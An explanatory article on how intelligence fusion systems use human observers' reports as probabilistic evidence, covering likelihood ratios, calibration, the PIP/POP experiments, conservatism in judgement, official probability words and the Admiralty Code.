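# People as observers in probabilistic intelligence fusion: how reliable their reports are and how much weight to give them

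## What it means to treat a person as a sensor

Information fusion is the practice of combining reports from several sources into one estimate. Much of the early work was military, such as tracking aircraft and identifying targets, and engineers have since applied the same methods to infrastructure monitoring and robotic search. A fusion system is software that takes in reports and computes one probability for each hypothesis. For most of the field's history, the reports came from devices such as radar and cameras. Some systems also take in reports from people. Engineers call such a person a human sensor, meaning that the system uses the person's reports as evidence and models the errors in them.

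A fusion system uses a radar's known chances of missing a target and of detecting one that is not there. Treating a person as a sensor means finding the same two probabilities for that person. This makes sense only if people's errors are regular enough to measure.

### Where people enter a fusion system

The best-known description of a fusion system comes from a working group of the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence research body, which divided the work into levels in 1991. Hall (2012) describes the six levels of the later version in *Multisource information fusion for critical infrastructure situation awareness*. Suppose a patrol must decide whether a vessel is smuggling. Level 0 cleans up the raw radar signal, and level 1 combines the sensors to estimate where the vessel is and what type it is. Level 2 relates the vessel to its surroundings, such as a second boat that has stopped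 beside it. Level 3 predicts what threat the vessel poses, level 4 redirects the sensors to improve the estimate, and level 5 manages what the users see. Hall adds that the levels overlap in real systems and are mainly useful for helping engineers communicate.

People can enter at almost any of these levels. A fisherman who radios that he saw crates pass between two boats is a witness. An analyst who labels what is on the patrol's video interprets sensor data, and knows only what the camera recorded about the vessel. Another analyst, who reads the whole file and puts the chance of smuggling at 70%, is a judge of probability. (In some systems of the 1960s, people judged likelihoods instead, and a computer calculated the probabilities from them.) The watch officer who checks whether the computed figure makes sense is a reviewer. One person may do several of these jobs in a single night, which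 complicates the design because each job is prone to different errors. A witness can misperceive an event, for example, and a reviewer can be swayed by the figure they have already seen.

Engineers call readings from devices hard data and reports from people soft data, though either kind can be wrong. The practical difference is where the error model comes from. As *Deep Value of Information Estimators for Collaborative Human-Machine Information Gathering* (2015) explains, designers usually take a device's error model from its hardware specifications or estimate it by calibration. They must approximate a person's error model, and the approximation depends on the interface through which the person reports.

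Radar can measure a boat's range and speed, but not whether it is smuggling. People are useful, according to Hall, because they can infer identity, intent and interactions with other people, which standard sensors do not supply. In 2012, Gross, Nagi and colleagues gave a similar reason for using soft data in intelligence analysis, because physical sensors have difficulty picking up subtle connections. People can also supply categories and context, such as the knowledge that honest fishermen don't work that bay in winter. Sometimes people are also present where devices are not. *Language-Aided State Estimation* (Miyoshi, Inoue and Fujimoto, 2025) uses the example of irrigation canals, which often have few water-level sensors but do have farmers walking past.

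Some of the older reasons for treating people as sensors have weakened more than the argument from intent. Hall's example of a task that would be hard to automate was identifying everything in a room that could hold a liquid, but image-recognition software now does much of that.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for changing a probability when a report comes in. Its simplest form uses odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

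posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability that a hypothesis is true before the report, and the posterior is that probability after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same report if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose one in five vessels on the patrol's route is smuggling. The prior probability is 0.2, so the prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Radar then detects a cue, such as an unexplained stop at sea, that is four times as likely from a smuggler as from an honest vessel. The odds become 0.25 × 4 = 1, a probability of 0.5. Next, an observer says "yes, smuggling". This observer says "yes" to 80% of smugglers (the hit rate) and to 20% of honest vessels (the false-alarm rate), so the likelihood ratio of the "yes" is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds become 1 × 4 = 4, a probability of 0.8.

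Counting vessels gives the same result. Of 1,000 vessels that produce the radar cue, 500 are smuggling and 500 are not. The observer says "yes" to 400 of the smugglers and 100 of the others, so 400 of the 500 "yes" answers are right. If the observer had said "no", the likelihood ratio would have been 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which would have cancelled the radar cue and returned the probability to 0.2.

A high hit rate alone does not make an observer's reports informative. An observer who says "yes" to every vessel has a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reports do not change the odds. An observer with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a "yes" after the radar cue gives a probability of only 0.67.

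Many systems work with the logarithm of the odds, because multiplication then becomes addition. In the vessel example, the terms to add are −1.39 for the prior and +1.39 each for the radar and the observer. A designer who trusts the observer less can multiply the observer's term by a number below 1, and this multiplier is the report's weight.

Multiplying the two likelihood ratios assumes that, among smugglers, the observer is no more likely to say "yes" when the radar cue has appeared than when it has not, and that the same is true among honest vessels. If a colleague tells the observer about the cue first, this assumption probably fails, and 0.8 is then too high.

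*Assessing the Believability of Evidence* (Tecuci, Schum and colleagues, 2016) stresses that evidence of an event is different from the event itself. The fisherman's report leaves doubt about whether crates really changed boats and whether that means smuggling. Suppose crates change boats in 90% of smuggling runs and 10% of honest trips. If we knew for certain that crates had changed boats, the likelihood ratio for smuggling would be 9. But suppose the fisherman reports a transfer 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't. The probability of his report is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the vessel is smuggling, and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 if it is not. This gives his report a likelihood ratio of about 2.8.

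Lawyers have the same problem with witnesses in court. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, derived general expressions for chains of this kind. The patrol's observer needs no such chain, because the rates of 0.8 and 0.2 already relate the observer's answers directly to smuggling.

### What "reliable" means

"Reliable" covers at least six properties, and a designer can test each of them separately.

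| Property | Meaning | A test for the patrol's observer |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Smugglers get higher probabilities, or more "yes" answers, than honest vessels | Compare the hit rate with the false-alarm rate on vessels that someone later searched |
| Calibration | Stated probabilities match observed frequencies | Take every vessel the observer put at 70% and count the smugglers |
| Coherence | A set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability | Ask separately for the chance of smuggling and of no smuggling, and check that they sum to 1 |
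| Stability over time | The same evidence gets the same answer on another day | Show the same recording twice, some weeks apart |
| Independence | The observer's errors do not follow those of other sources | Among honest vessels, check whether the observer and the radar raise false alarms together more often than chance would produce |
| Honesty | The observer reports what they believe | Look for a motive to mislead, and compare the report with what the observer could have seen |

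Coherence and stability are easier to check because nobody needs to know what the vessel was carrying. Measuring discrimination and calibration does require knowing that, and a patrol usually finds out only for the vessels it boards. If the patrol boards only vessels that already look suspicious, the measured error rates may not hold for the rest.

An observer can be well calibrated but unable to tell cases apart, and the reverse is also possible. Imagine 100 vessels, 20 of them smuggling. Anna gives every vessel a 20% chance of smuggling. She is perfectly calibrated, because 20% of them are smuggling, but her reports don't help pick out the smugglers. Ben gives each smuggler 90% and each honest vessel 60%. He is badly calibrated, since none of the 80 vessels he put at 60% was smuggling, but he separates the two groups without a mistake. If the same pattern holds on new vessels, the system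 can read his 90% as "yes" and his 60% as "no" and be right every time. No correction can do the same for Anna's reports, because she gives every vessel the same number. An auditor who checked only calibration would therefore make the mistake of keeping Anna and dismissing Ben.

Stability is easy to overlook because devices mostly have it. *Human-Machine Inference Networks for Smart Decision Making* (Vempaty, Kailkhura and Varshney, 2018) describes earlier work that compared people with machines at combining other agents' decisions into one. The best rule for that task is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output, but people typically used non-deterministic rules that varied with several factors. A confusion matrix, the table of how often a source gives each answer for each true state, can record this variation on average, but the designer cannot use it to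 determine what a particular answer will be.

Honesty is a separate matter, because a dishonest observer may see perfectly well. In *Intelligence Analysis*, the opening chapter of their book, Tecuci, Schum and their co-authors distinguish a human source's competence (access to the event and understanding of it) from the source's credibility (veracity, objectivity and accuracy of observation). Neither implies the other, and they say that intelligence analysts often mistake competence for evidence of credibility. A lookout in the smugglers' pay has excellent access to the facts and understands them completely. If he always lied, the system could reverse his answers, but he chooses when to lie, so the error rates measured on unimportant nights may not apply on the important one.

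### A report is not a decision

Geng and Varshney (2023), in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Smart Decision Making*, distinguish two roles for people in a network of humans and machines. People can act as sensors, making local judgements that they pass on to a decision maker, or they can be the decision maker and judge from the machines' measurements.

The same words can be an observer's report or a commander's order. When the observer says "that vessel is smuggling", the statement is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, and other evidence can outweigh it. When the commander says "board that vessel", the order is an exercise of authority. It has no likelihood ratio, and it depends on factors outside the probability, such as the law and the consequences of being wrong. A probability of 0.8 might justify a boarding but fall far short of justifying gunfire. The commander may also hold a veto,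 which stops an action whatever probability the system has computed.

Confusing the two roles produces wrong probabilities. Suppose the commander sees a probability of 0.8 on the screen and orders a boarding, and a clerk logs the vessel as "confirmed suspicious". If a second system treats this entry as a new "yes" report with a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds rise from 4 to 16 and the probability from 0.8 to 0.94, although nobody has looked at the vessel again.

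### How research on combining hard and soft data developed

Roboticists were among the first to include people in Bayesian calculations. *Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search* (2018) cites Kaupp and colleagues (2007) on human-robot teams that fuse information, and Bourgault and colleagues (2008) on human-robot cooperation in sensor networks. *HARPS* (2021), on robots that plan and sense with human help, cites "Using humans as sensors in robotic search" (2009) by Lewis and colleagues.

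Hall and Jordan came to the subject from military data fusion. In their book *Human-centered Information Fusion*, they argued that mobile phones had turned the public into a possible network of observers, and they listed the problems this raised: how to direct observers who are not under anyone's command, how to question them without biasing them, how to turn a sentence such as "I see a man near the car" into a number, and how to tell how reliable an observer is and whether an observation is true.

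The US Army Research Office funded a five-year university programme on these questions, which the University at Buffalo led with Pennsylvania State University, Iona College and Tennessee State University. Its first line of research was characterising soft sources, including human observers. *Network Based Hard/Soft Information Fusion*, Penn State's summary of its share of the work, lists a synthetic data set as one of the accomplishments and the availability of calibrated hard and soft data as one of the challenges.

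Some work from this period did use measured human errors. *Towards context-aware hard/soft information fusion* (2011) took people's estimates of a stranger's age and adjusted the expected error for conditions that experiments had shown to affect accuracy. Instead of likelihood ratios, it used fuzzy membership functions, which score how well a report matches a category. An observer's error rate depends on the conditions, so the patrol's figures of 0.8 and 0.2 may be right for one kilometre by day but wrong for five kilometres at night.

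Later robotics work accounted for false reports. In *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing* (2021), Wakayama and Ahmed use other sensors' data to update the probability that a person's statement is correct. They also describe an earlier method that estimates observers' false-alarm and miss rates together with the state of the world.

By 2025 language models had made Hall and Jordan's translation problem much easier to solve. In *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations*, Sitdhipol, Sukprasongdee and colleagues (2025) asked 56 online workers whether phrases such as "in front of" fitted marked points on maps. They used the answers to train a network that turns a phrase into a likelihood for every point on a map. They ran 150 simulated searches for a suspicious bag, in which typed sentences and a robot's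 camera readings updated the same probability map. The search took an average of 1,054 steps with both sources, 2,021 with the robot's readings alone and 1,804 with the sentences alone.

This is a large gain, but the set-up gave the person an advantage. The robot's detector had a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, like the patrol's observer. But the person saw the bag's true position on the map whenever a security camera covered it, so they could describe the position vaguely but could hardly mistake something else for the bag.

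Miyoshi and colleagues model the human sensor in two steps. The person first perceives a water level with some random error, then rounds it to one of a few coarse levels and puts that into words. A classifier uses the words to estimate the probability of each coarse level, and the estimator uses these probabilities to reweight its candidate estimates for the canal. The researchers collected 2,454 pairs of levels and texts by asking online participants what they would post on seeing a river at a given level. In 1,000 simulated runs, the mean squared error was 0.73 with no observations and 0.49 with the texts.

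Real people supplied the wording in this experiment, but the researchers simulated the errors in judging a canal's depth, using a normal distribution they chose. Both 2025 studies are therefore good evidence that software can turn sentences into likelihoods. They offer very little evidence on Hall and Jordan's other question, how reliable the observer is, because the experimenters set the observer's reliability in advance in both studies.

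## Choosing what to ask people for: an observation, a likelihood or a conclusion

The fisherman saw crates pass between two boats. The patrol could ask him what he saw, how much more probable such a transfer is if the vessel is smuggling than if it is honest, or how probable it is that the vessel is smuggling. Each answer belongs at a different place in Bayes' theorem, and a designer who puts one in the wrong place will get a wrong probability even if the witness is honest and competent.

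Asking "What did you see?" demands the least of the observer, since he only has to remember what he saw and describe it. The software can use his answer only if it has his error rates and the rates at which smugglers and honest crews move crates at sea. With the figures used earlier, his report has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8.

Asking "How much more probable is this if the vessel is smuggling?" shifts part of that work to the person. They have to compare how likely the evidence would be if the vessel were a smuggler and if it were an honest trader. They do not need to know how common smuggling is, and should not let it affect their answer. The software then needs only a prior, which it multiplies by that answer.

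A person asked "How probable is it that the vessel is smuggling?" must start from a sensible base rate, judge each piece of evidence and combine the results. The software must then work out how much of the answer is new information, which makes this the hardest kind of answer for it to use, even though it looks like the easiest.

### PIP and POP

The US Air Force paid for the best-known early experiments on this choice. Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, proposed a design called PIP, for probabilistic information processing. In PIP, experts estimate a likelihood ratio for each report and a computer combines the ratios by Bayes' theorem. In the rival design, POP, people read the same reports and estimate the posterior odds themselves.

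Edwards preferred observed frequencies to human estimates where a situation repeats often enough to count. But nobody can count how often Russia launches 25 reconnaissance satellites in three days when it plans to attack within the hour. He saw no alternative to expert judgement for questions of that kind, which he thought typical of military command.

He had a practical reason for asking for ratios. The researchers had first meant to ask for plain likelihoods, such as the probability of a given report if war were coming. Six of them tried this on all 777 reports they had written for the main experiment but couldn't do it, because irrelevant detail kept changing the answer. One report described a cake at a diplomatic reception, decorated with a flag and candied flowers. Changing the flowers to candied edelweiss makes the report less probable whether or not war is coming, so both likelihoods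 fall but their ratio stays the same. The patrol would have the same trouble with "a blue boat stopped for eleven minutes", so it should ask whether the event is more probable from a smuggler or from an honest vessel, and how many times more.

In the main experiment, paid students played duty operators in the basement of the Pentagon in an imaginary 1975. Edwards recruited 75 students, trained them for about ten hours in the history of this invented world, and kept the 36 who did best in a two-hour examination. These 36 worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 reports from a missile-warning radar, reconnaissance satellites and an intelligence service. After each report, they compared each of five possible wars with continued peace.

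Ten participants worked in the PIP group, which later lost two, and ten in the POP group. Another ten, the PEP group, named a fair price for an insurance policy that would pay 100 if a particular war broke out. This was as close as the researchers could come to existing practice. The remaining six, the PUP group, stated the probability of each war.

The four groups largely agreed on which way the evidence pointed, but PIP's odds moved much further. When PIP's final odds were 99 to 1 in favour of a war (a probability of 0.99), the fitted odds were 4 to 1 (0.80) for POP, 4.6 to 1 (0.82) for PUP and 1.9 to 1 (0.66) for PEP. On the log-odds scale, POP moved 0.42 times as far as PIP, and PEP 0.27 times as far. Edwards concluded that PIP was at least twice as efficient as its nearest competitor.

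Calling this "efficient" is questionable, because moving further is better only if the evidence justifies it, and nobody could say whether it did. The researchers had invented the reports, such as one of a rise in the output of Soviet parachute factories, so there were no true likelihood ratios to check the estimates against. If the PIP students had exaggerated every ratio, PIP would have looked even more efficient. Edwards acknowledged that there was no objective standard. He argued that when several systems end up favouring the same hypothesis, the best is the one that needs the least information to get there, provided that contrary evidence can shift it as easily as the others. He also admitted that the reports were mostly unconnected with each other, which may have favoured a method in which people judge them one at a time.

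A smaller experiment tested whether the people estimating likelihood ratios should see the system's current probabilities. Eleven of the same students took part, six with the probabilities on the screen and five without. Those who saw them moved only 0.65 times as far on the log-odds scale as those who didn't. Edwards thought they partly adjusted their ratios until the screen showed the probability they wanted, which turns PIP back into something like POP. The sample is very small, but hiding the probabilities does little harm if the estimators don't need them for anything else.

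### A test with right answers

In a doctoral experiment that forms part of Edwards's report, Lawrence Phillips used a task in which answers could be checked against an objective standard. His participants were six editors of the student newspaper at the University of Michigan. A computer counted how often each of 30 letter pairs began and ended words in the editors' own editorials. The pair TH, for example, began words about 12 times as often as it ended them. The editors knew their writing well but had never counted letter pairs in it.

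In the PIP task, the editors judged one letter pair at a time, saying whether it was more common at the beginning or the end of words, and how many times more common. In the POP task, they imagined one bag holding all the beginnings and another holding all the endings. Phillips showed them ten letter pairs from one of the bags and, after each pair, asked for the odds on which bag the pairs came from.

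The POP answers were far too cautious. The editors' odds were about a twentieth of the correct odds when the pairs came from the bag of beginnings, and less than a thousandth when they came from the bag of endings.

When Phillips instead computed the odds from the editors' own likelihood ratios, the results were mixed. Edwards described them as roughly comparable with the correct odds, sometimes more extreme and sometimes less. That description is generous, because in one of the four sets of results the median odds favoured the wrong bag. This happened because most of the editors' ratios were biased towards "beginning", and multiplying them compounds the bias. If every ratio is 1.2 times too high, the odds after ten letter pairs are about six times too high (1.2¹⁰). One editor's ratios were biased by a factor of 3.7 in the first round, which would compound to a factor of more than 400,000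 over ten pairs.

Phillips could divide out each editor's bias only because he knew the right answers. After this correction, the computed odds fell between the correct odds and the odds the editors had stated directly. PIP therefore combined evidence better than POP, but it also removed the caution that had kept a consistent bias from growing.

The results Edwards reviews from other laboratories are also mixed. In a 1965 study, nurses judged likelihood ratios for patients' signs and symptoms, and also the probability of each possible condition. The odds computed from their ratios were considerably higher than the odds implied by those probabilities. As in the war simulation, the two methods gave different results, but the study did not show which was right. In a 1963 study of a simulated bombing task, PIP did slightly worse than direct judgement, apparently because the participants used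 a simpler model of the task than the experimenters had intended.

### Why people revise too little

Psychologists call it conservatism when people revise a probability less than Bayes' theorem requires. Phillips and Edwards demonstrated it with bags of poker chips. In one version, each bag held either 60% blue chips or 60% red. People saw chips drawn from one bag and gave the probability that it was mostly blue. When the draws included 25 more blue chips than red, the correct probability was above 0.9999, but people answered 0.80 to 0.90.

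One explanation is that people underrate each piece of evidence, as five of the six editors did in the PIP task. Their ratios rose and fell less than the true ones.

People may also judge each piece of evidence well enough but combine the pieces badly. In an experiment by Phillips, Hays and Edwards, students were given the numerical likelihoods, so they had no evidence to misjudge, yet they answered between 0.50 and 0.75 where the right answer was 0.95. The editors' POP answers suggest how this can happen. The editors treated most letter pairs as nearly worthless and watched for a few conspicuous ones, such as TH and HE. This habit would be harmful in surveillance if most of the evidence is weak and useful only in quantity.

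People may also be reluctant to give extreme numbers, whatever they believe. The form of the answer does affect how extreme it is. In the poker-chip experiments, people gave more extreme answers as odds than as probabilities, though still not extreme enough. In the war simulation, the PEP group's insurance prices were equivalent to probabilities, but they moved only about two-thirds as far on the log-odds scale as the probabilities the PUP group stated.

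These explanations are compatible, and Phillips found signs of both misjudged evidence and poor combination in the same six people. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. A computer can take over the combining, and a scale marked in odds may help with the reluctance. But if people misjudge the evidence itself, the computer will multiply their mistaken estimates together.

Nor are people always conservative. Phillips and Edwards described the size of the error with a power, c:

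posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)ᶜ

A person who follows Bayes' theorem has a c of 1, where c is the weight in the log-odds form. Among 12 people who stated odds, the average c was 0.32 for bags split 85–15, 0.52 for 70–30 and 1.42 for 55–45. In the 55–45 case each chip was weak evidence, and people overreacted to it. If the patrol's analyst has a c of 0.5, a likelihood ratio of 4 has the effect of a ratio of 2, and a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.67 instead of 0.8.

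### When the source may be wrong

The poker-chip experiments gave people evidence they could trust. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, gave 22 newly trained US Army image interpreters evidence from agents who sometimes lied. Each problem had two urns, one with mostly red balls and the other with the same proportion of blue. An agent reported the colours of balls drawn from one of the urns. The problem stated the agent's reliability, meaning how often the agent named the right colour, which ranged from 60% to 100%. The interpreters chose the urn the balls more likely came from and gave the odds in its favour.

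In 1,320 problems, participants chose the less likely urn only once. The odds they gave were much less accurate. With a perfectly reliable agent, their odds were generally too cautious, as the work on conservatism would predict. As the agent's reliability fell, participants did not lower their odds nearly enough, and at 60% reliability the odds were generally too extreme.

The interpreters' own accounts explain why. Of the 21 whose answers Johnson analysed, 20 said that they had worked out odds as if the report were true and then multiplied by the agent's reliability. Suppose one urn has 95 red balls in 100 and the other has 5, and an agent with 60% reliability reports a single red ball. If the report were certain, the likelihood ratio would be 19. The interpreters' rule gives 19 × 0.6 = 11.4, a probability of 0.92. The correct calculation includes the balls whose colour the agent gets wrong:

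- Probability of a "red" report from the mostly red urn: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59
- Probability of a "red" report from the mostly blue urn: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.41

The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.59/0.41, or about 1.4, and the probability is 0.59. The interpreters' rule is most wrong when an unreliable source reports something that would be very strong evidence if true.

Johnson warned that his tasks were simple and that someone should repeat the work in more realistic conditions. Analysts also don't have an exact percentage for the reliability of real informants. But software can easily account for a source's error rates, a calculation that nearly all of his interpreters got wrong. A designer can ask the analyst what a report would mean if it were true, and leave the error rates to the software.

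### Choosing is easier than estimating

Johnson's interpreters were nearly perfect at choosing an urn but poor at stating the odds. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, help explain how both can be true. They reanalysed older experiments in which students knew the prior probability of each of two bingo cages, saw a sample of balls from one of them, and said which cage the sample was more likely to have come from. They measured efficiency, which is a person's chance of picking the right cage divided by that of a perfect user of Bayes' theorem.

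Efficiency averaged 96.5% for 79 students at the University of Wisconsin, although only about 82% of their choices matched those of a perfect Bayesian. Most of their mistakes were on near ties, where the wrong choice reduces efficiency only slightly. In the Californian experiments, efficiency averaged about 93% across 221 students.

A person picking a cage only needs to know which side of 0.5 the probability is on. Someone who halved the log-odds of both the prior and the evidence would be very conservative but would still pick the right cage every time, because halving never moves a probability across 0.5. High efficiency is therefore weak evidence that the same people could give a fusion system usable probabilities. It better supports asking people for a simple "yes" or "no" and taking the number from measured error rates.

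The averages also hide differences between people. When Mu and colleagues fitted a model with three types to the Wisconsin data, they classed 32% of the students as close to Bayesian. The fitted coefficients imply that another 24% gave too much weight to the prior and 44% gave too much to the sample. (The paper's text swaps these two groups' labels.) The division is rough because the model sorted only 79 people into three types. But if it is approximately right, a designer who corrected everyone for conservatism would make the largest group's estimates worse.

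The researchers gave ChatGPT the same tasks. GPT-3.5, an early version, was 12.1% less efficient than the Wisconsin students and often ignored the prior. GPT-4 was about level with people, and GPT-4o was 1% ahead of them. In a limited test, o1 came close to 100% efficiency. These models are now old, and the comparison is less relevant to fusion than it may appear. The instructions gave the contents of both cages, so an ordinary program could calculate the right answer exactly. The patrol's difficulty is knowing how often honest vessels stop at sea, and the cage tasks did not test that kind of judgement in people or language models.

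### A conclusion fed in as evidence

Suppose an analyst reads the file on a vessel and puts the probability of smuggling at 0.7, and the system's prior is 0.2. The new probability depends on where the analyst started. Rearranging Bayes' theorem gives the likelihood ratio behind a stated conclusion:

implied likelihood ratio = stated posterior odds ÷ the analyst's prior odds

The stated odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. The system multiplies its own prior odds of 0.25 by the implied ratio.

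| Analyst's starting probability | Implied likelihood ratio | Fused probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.33/0.25 = 9.3 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 2.33/1 = 2.3 | 0.37 |

An analyst who reports 0.7 after starting from 0.2 has already allowed for the fact that most vessels are honest, and has found strong evidence against this one. One who started from 0.5 has found much weaker evidence. The system cannot tell from the 0.7 alone where the analyst started. An analyst who has never heard the base rate may well start near 0.5 without noticing.

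The system also needs a record of what the analyst read. Suppose the analyst started from 0.2 and the file included the radar cue, which the system has already used to raise its own probability to 0.5. Multiplying the system's odds by 9.3 gives a probability of 0.90, but this counts the radar twice. The radar accounts for a ratio of 4, so the rest of the file contributes 9.3/4 = 2.3, and the correct probability is 0.70. Even this correction assumes that the analyst gave the radar its full weight, which is doubtful given the research on conservatism.

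An analyst's conclusion can be used as evidence only if the analyst also records a starting probability and lists the evidence behind the conclusion. If the analyst says "likely" instead of 0.7, someone must turn the word into a number before the conclusion can be used.

### Which request suits which task

The designer should ask for an observation when the person has witnessed something and the designer can measure how often such reports are wrong. This covers lookouts, passing fishermen and people who label video. It also covers the patrol's observer, whose "yes, smuggling" sounds like a conclusion but has known hit and false-alarm rates.

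Likelihood ratios suit evidence so unusual that nobody has recorded how often it occurs, provided that the expert knows how honest crews behave as well as how smugglers do. The expert should not see the current probability estimate, and someone should check the ratios for consistent bias on cases with known answers. Experts should also judge some pieces of evidence together. In Edwards's example, a murder suspect is left-handed and the blow came from behind and to the left. Each fact alone means little, so an expert who judged them separately would miss most of their value.

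Asking for a conclusion makes sense when the analyst can't break the evidence into parts, or when the patrol wants a second opinion on the computed figure. The system should then display the analyst's 0.7 beside its own probability and leave it out of the multiplication. If the two figures are far apart, the analyst and the watch officer can look for the piece of evidence they disagree about.

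## Recording reports: probability words, source ratings and numbers

An analyst who puts the chance of smuggling at 0.7 will usually write "likely" instead of the number, perhaps with a separate sentence on how confident they are. If the information came from an informant, the report will also have a rating code such as B2. Agencies designed these conventions for human readers rather than for software.

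### Official probability words

American analysts work under the current version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, a scale from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets their standards. The British ranges below come from PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

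| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
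| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

Adjacent American ranges share endpoints, so a probability of exactly 20% fits two terms, while the British ranges have gaps that leave some probabilities without a term. After the radar cue, the patrol puts the probability of smuggling at 50%. An American analyst would call this a "roughly even chance", but a British analyst has no term for it, because "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%. After the observer's "yes", the probability rises to 80%, which is "highly likely" in Britain and either "likely" or "very likely" in the United States.

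Probability words lose information even when the reader knows the range each one covers. The American "likely" covers odds from 1.2 to 4. The British "almost certain" covers both 95% and 99.9%, which are odds of 19 and 999. That difference may not matter to a person deciding whether to board a vessel, but a system that multiplies odds will give very different answers depending on which figure it uses.

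### Confidence is a separate statement

Both governments distinguish the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence in that probability. ODNI bases confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. To avoid confusion, it forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence.

Suppose five of the last ten vessels of one type were smuggling, as were 500 of the last 1,000 of another type. Both records give a probability of 50%, but the second deserves more confidence. If the next five vessels of each type all turn out to be smugglers, the first figure rises to 67% and the second stays close to 50%. A patrol can therefore use confidence to help decide whether to look for more evidence before it acts.

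Software should store the confidence level beside the probability and not multiply the two. If a designer set "moderate confidence" to 0.6 and multiplied it by the analyst's probability of 0.7, the result would be 0.42, which would imply that the vessel is probably honest. Nobody involved believes that. Johnson's image interpreters made the same mistake with unreliable agents.

British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low by considering the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. A low rating could therefore mean a poor source, which calls for a second source, or a fast-moving vessel, which calls for a report that expires quickly. PHIA also asks analysts to state where the remaining uncertainty comes from, and that statement will be more useful to a designer than the rating.

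### How differently people read the words

Official ranges help only if readers apply them. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Each participant saw a chart linking 12 people to an insurgent group. The links had labels such as "likely", and participants marked the probability, from 0 to 100%, that each person belonged to the group. The charts did not show the official ranges.

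"Remote chance" means at most about 5% on the British scale. Participants put it anywhere from 5% to 65%, with a median of 30%, compared with 10% for "highly unlikely". Their median for "realistic possibility" was 60%, although it officially means less than 50%. For the other British terms, the medians were within five percentage points of the middle of the official range. The participants were reading English as a second language. Native English speakers might do better with "remote chance", but allies share reports in English.

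Individual answers varied much more than the medians. The gap between the highest and lowest answers for a word averaged 64 percentage points. A single unusual answer can produce a gap that large, so it overstates how much typical readers disagree. But older experiments also found wide differences. Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, cites one by Johnson in which officers' figures ranged from 0.10 to 0.99 for "probable" and from 0 to 0.70 for "improbable". But in an experiment by Wark, 90% of participants agreed that "probably" meant about 0.75.

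Dhami and colleagues also tested whether pictures would work better than words. In one chart the links varied from white to black, and in another from thin to thick. The gap between the highest and lowest answers averaged 56 points for darkness and 53 for thickness, but neither was a statistically significant improvement on words. Nobody had told the participants how to read the links, and about a fifth of them took darker links to mean a lower probability. A legend would prevent this, but if it gives a probability for each shade, the chart might as well show the probabilities themselves.

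The experiment did not include a chart with numbers, so it cannot show how much numbers would have reduced the spread. Dhami and colleagues report that earlier attempts to fix the meaning of words by giving them official ranges were largely ineffective, because people can't easily set aside the meanings they already have. They expect people to interpret numbers more consistently. Numbers have a clear advantage for a fusion system because the software receives the value the analyst types, such as 0.7. The analyst's estimate may still be wrong, but no reader can add another error by misinterpreting it.

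PHIA prefers words because numbers can make a judgement look more precise than it is. That is a reasonable concern when a minister reads the report, but a weaker objection to storing a number in a database, because the analyst can enter a range such as 0.6 to 0.8 and still write "likely" in the report.

If the patrol has only words, it should keep a separate conversion from words to numbers for each analyst. When the Dutch participants saw the same word twice in a chart, they gave the same figure 84% of the time, and their two answers differed by an average of only three points. Both copies were on the page at once, which made consistency easy. Even so, people seem to be much more consistent with themselves than with each other, so one analyst's "likely" may be a usable measurement even if a single conversion for all analysts would not be.

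### The Admiralty Code

Probability words describe a judgement, while the Admiralty Code describes a piece of information and its source. NATO members use the code to grade reports with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed |
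| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

In a report rated B2, the B means that the officer has only minor doubts about the source, who has given valid information most of the time. The 2 means that no other source has confirmed the information, but it is consistent with the other information the officer has. Under NATO doctrine, officers should judge the letter and the number independently.

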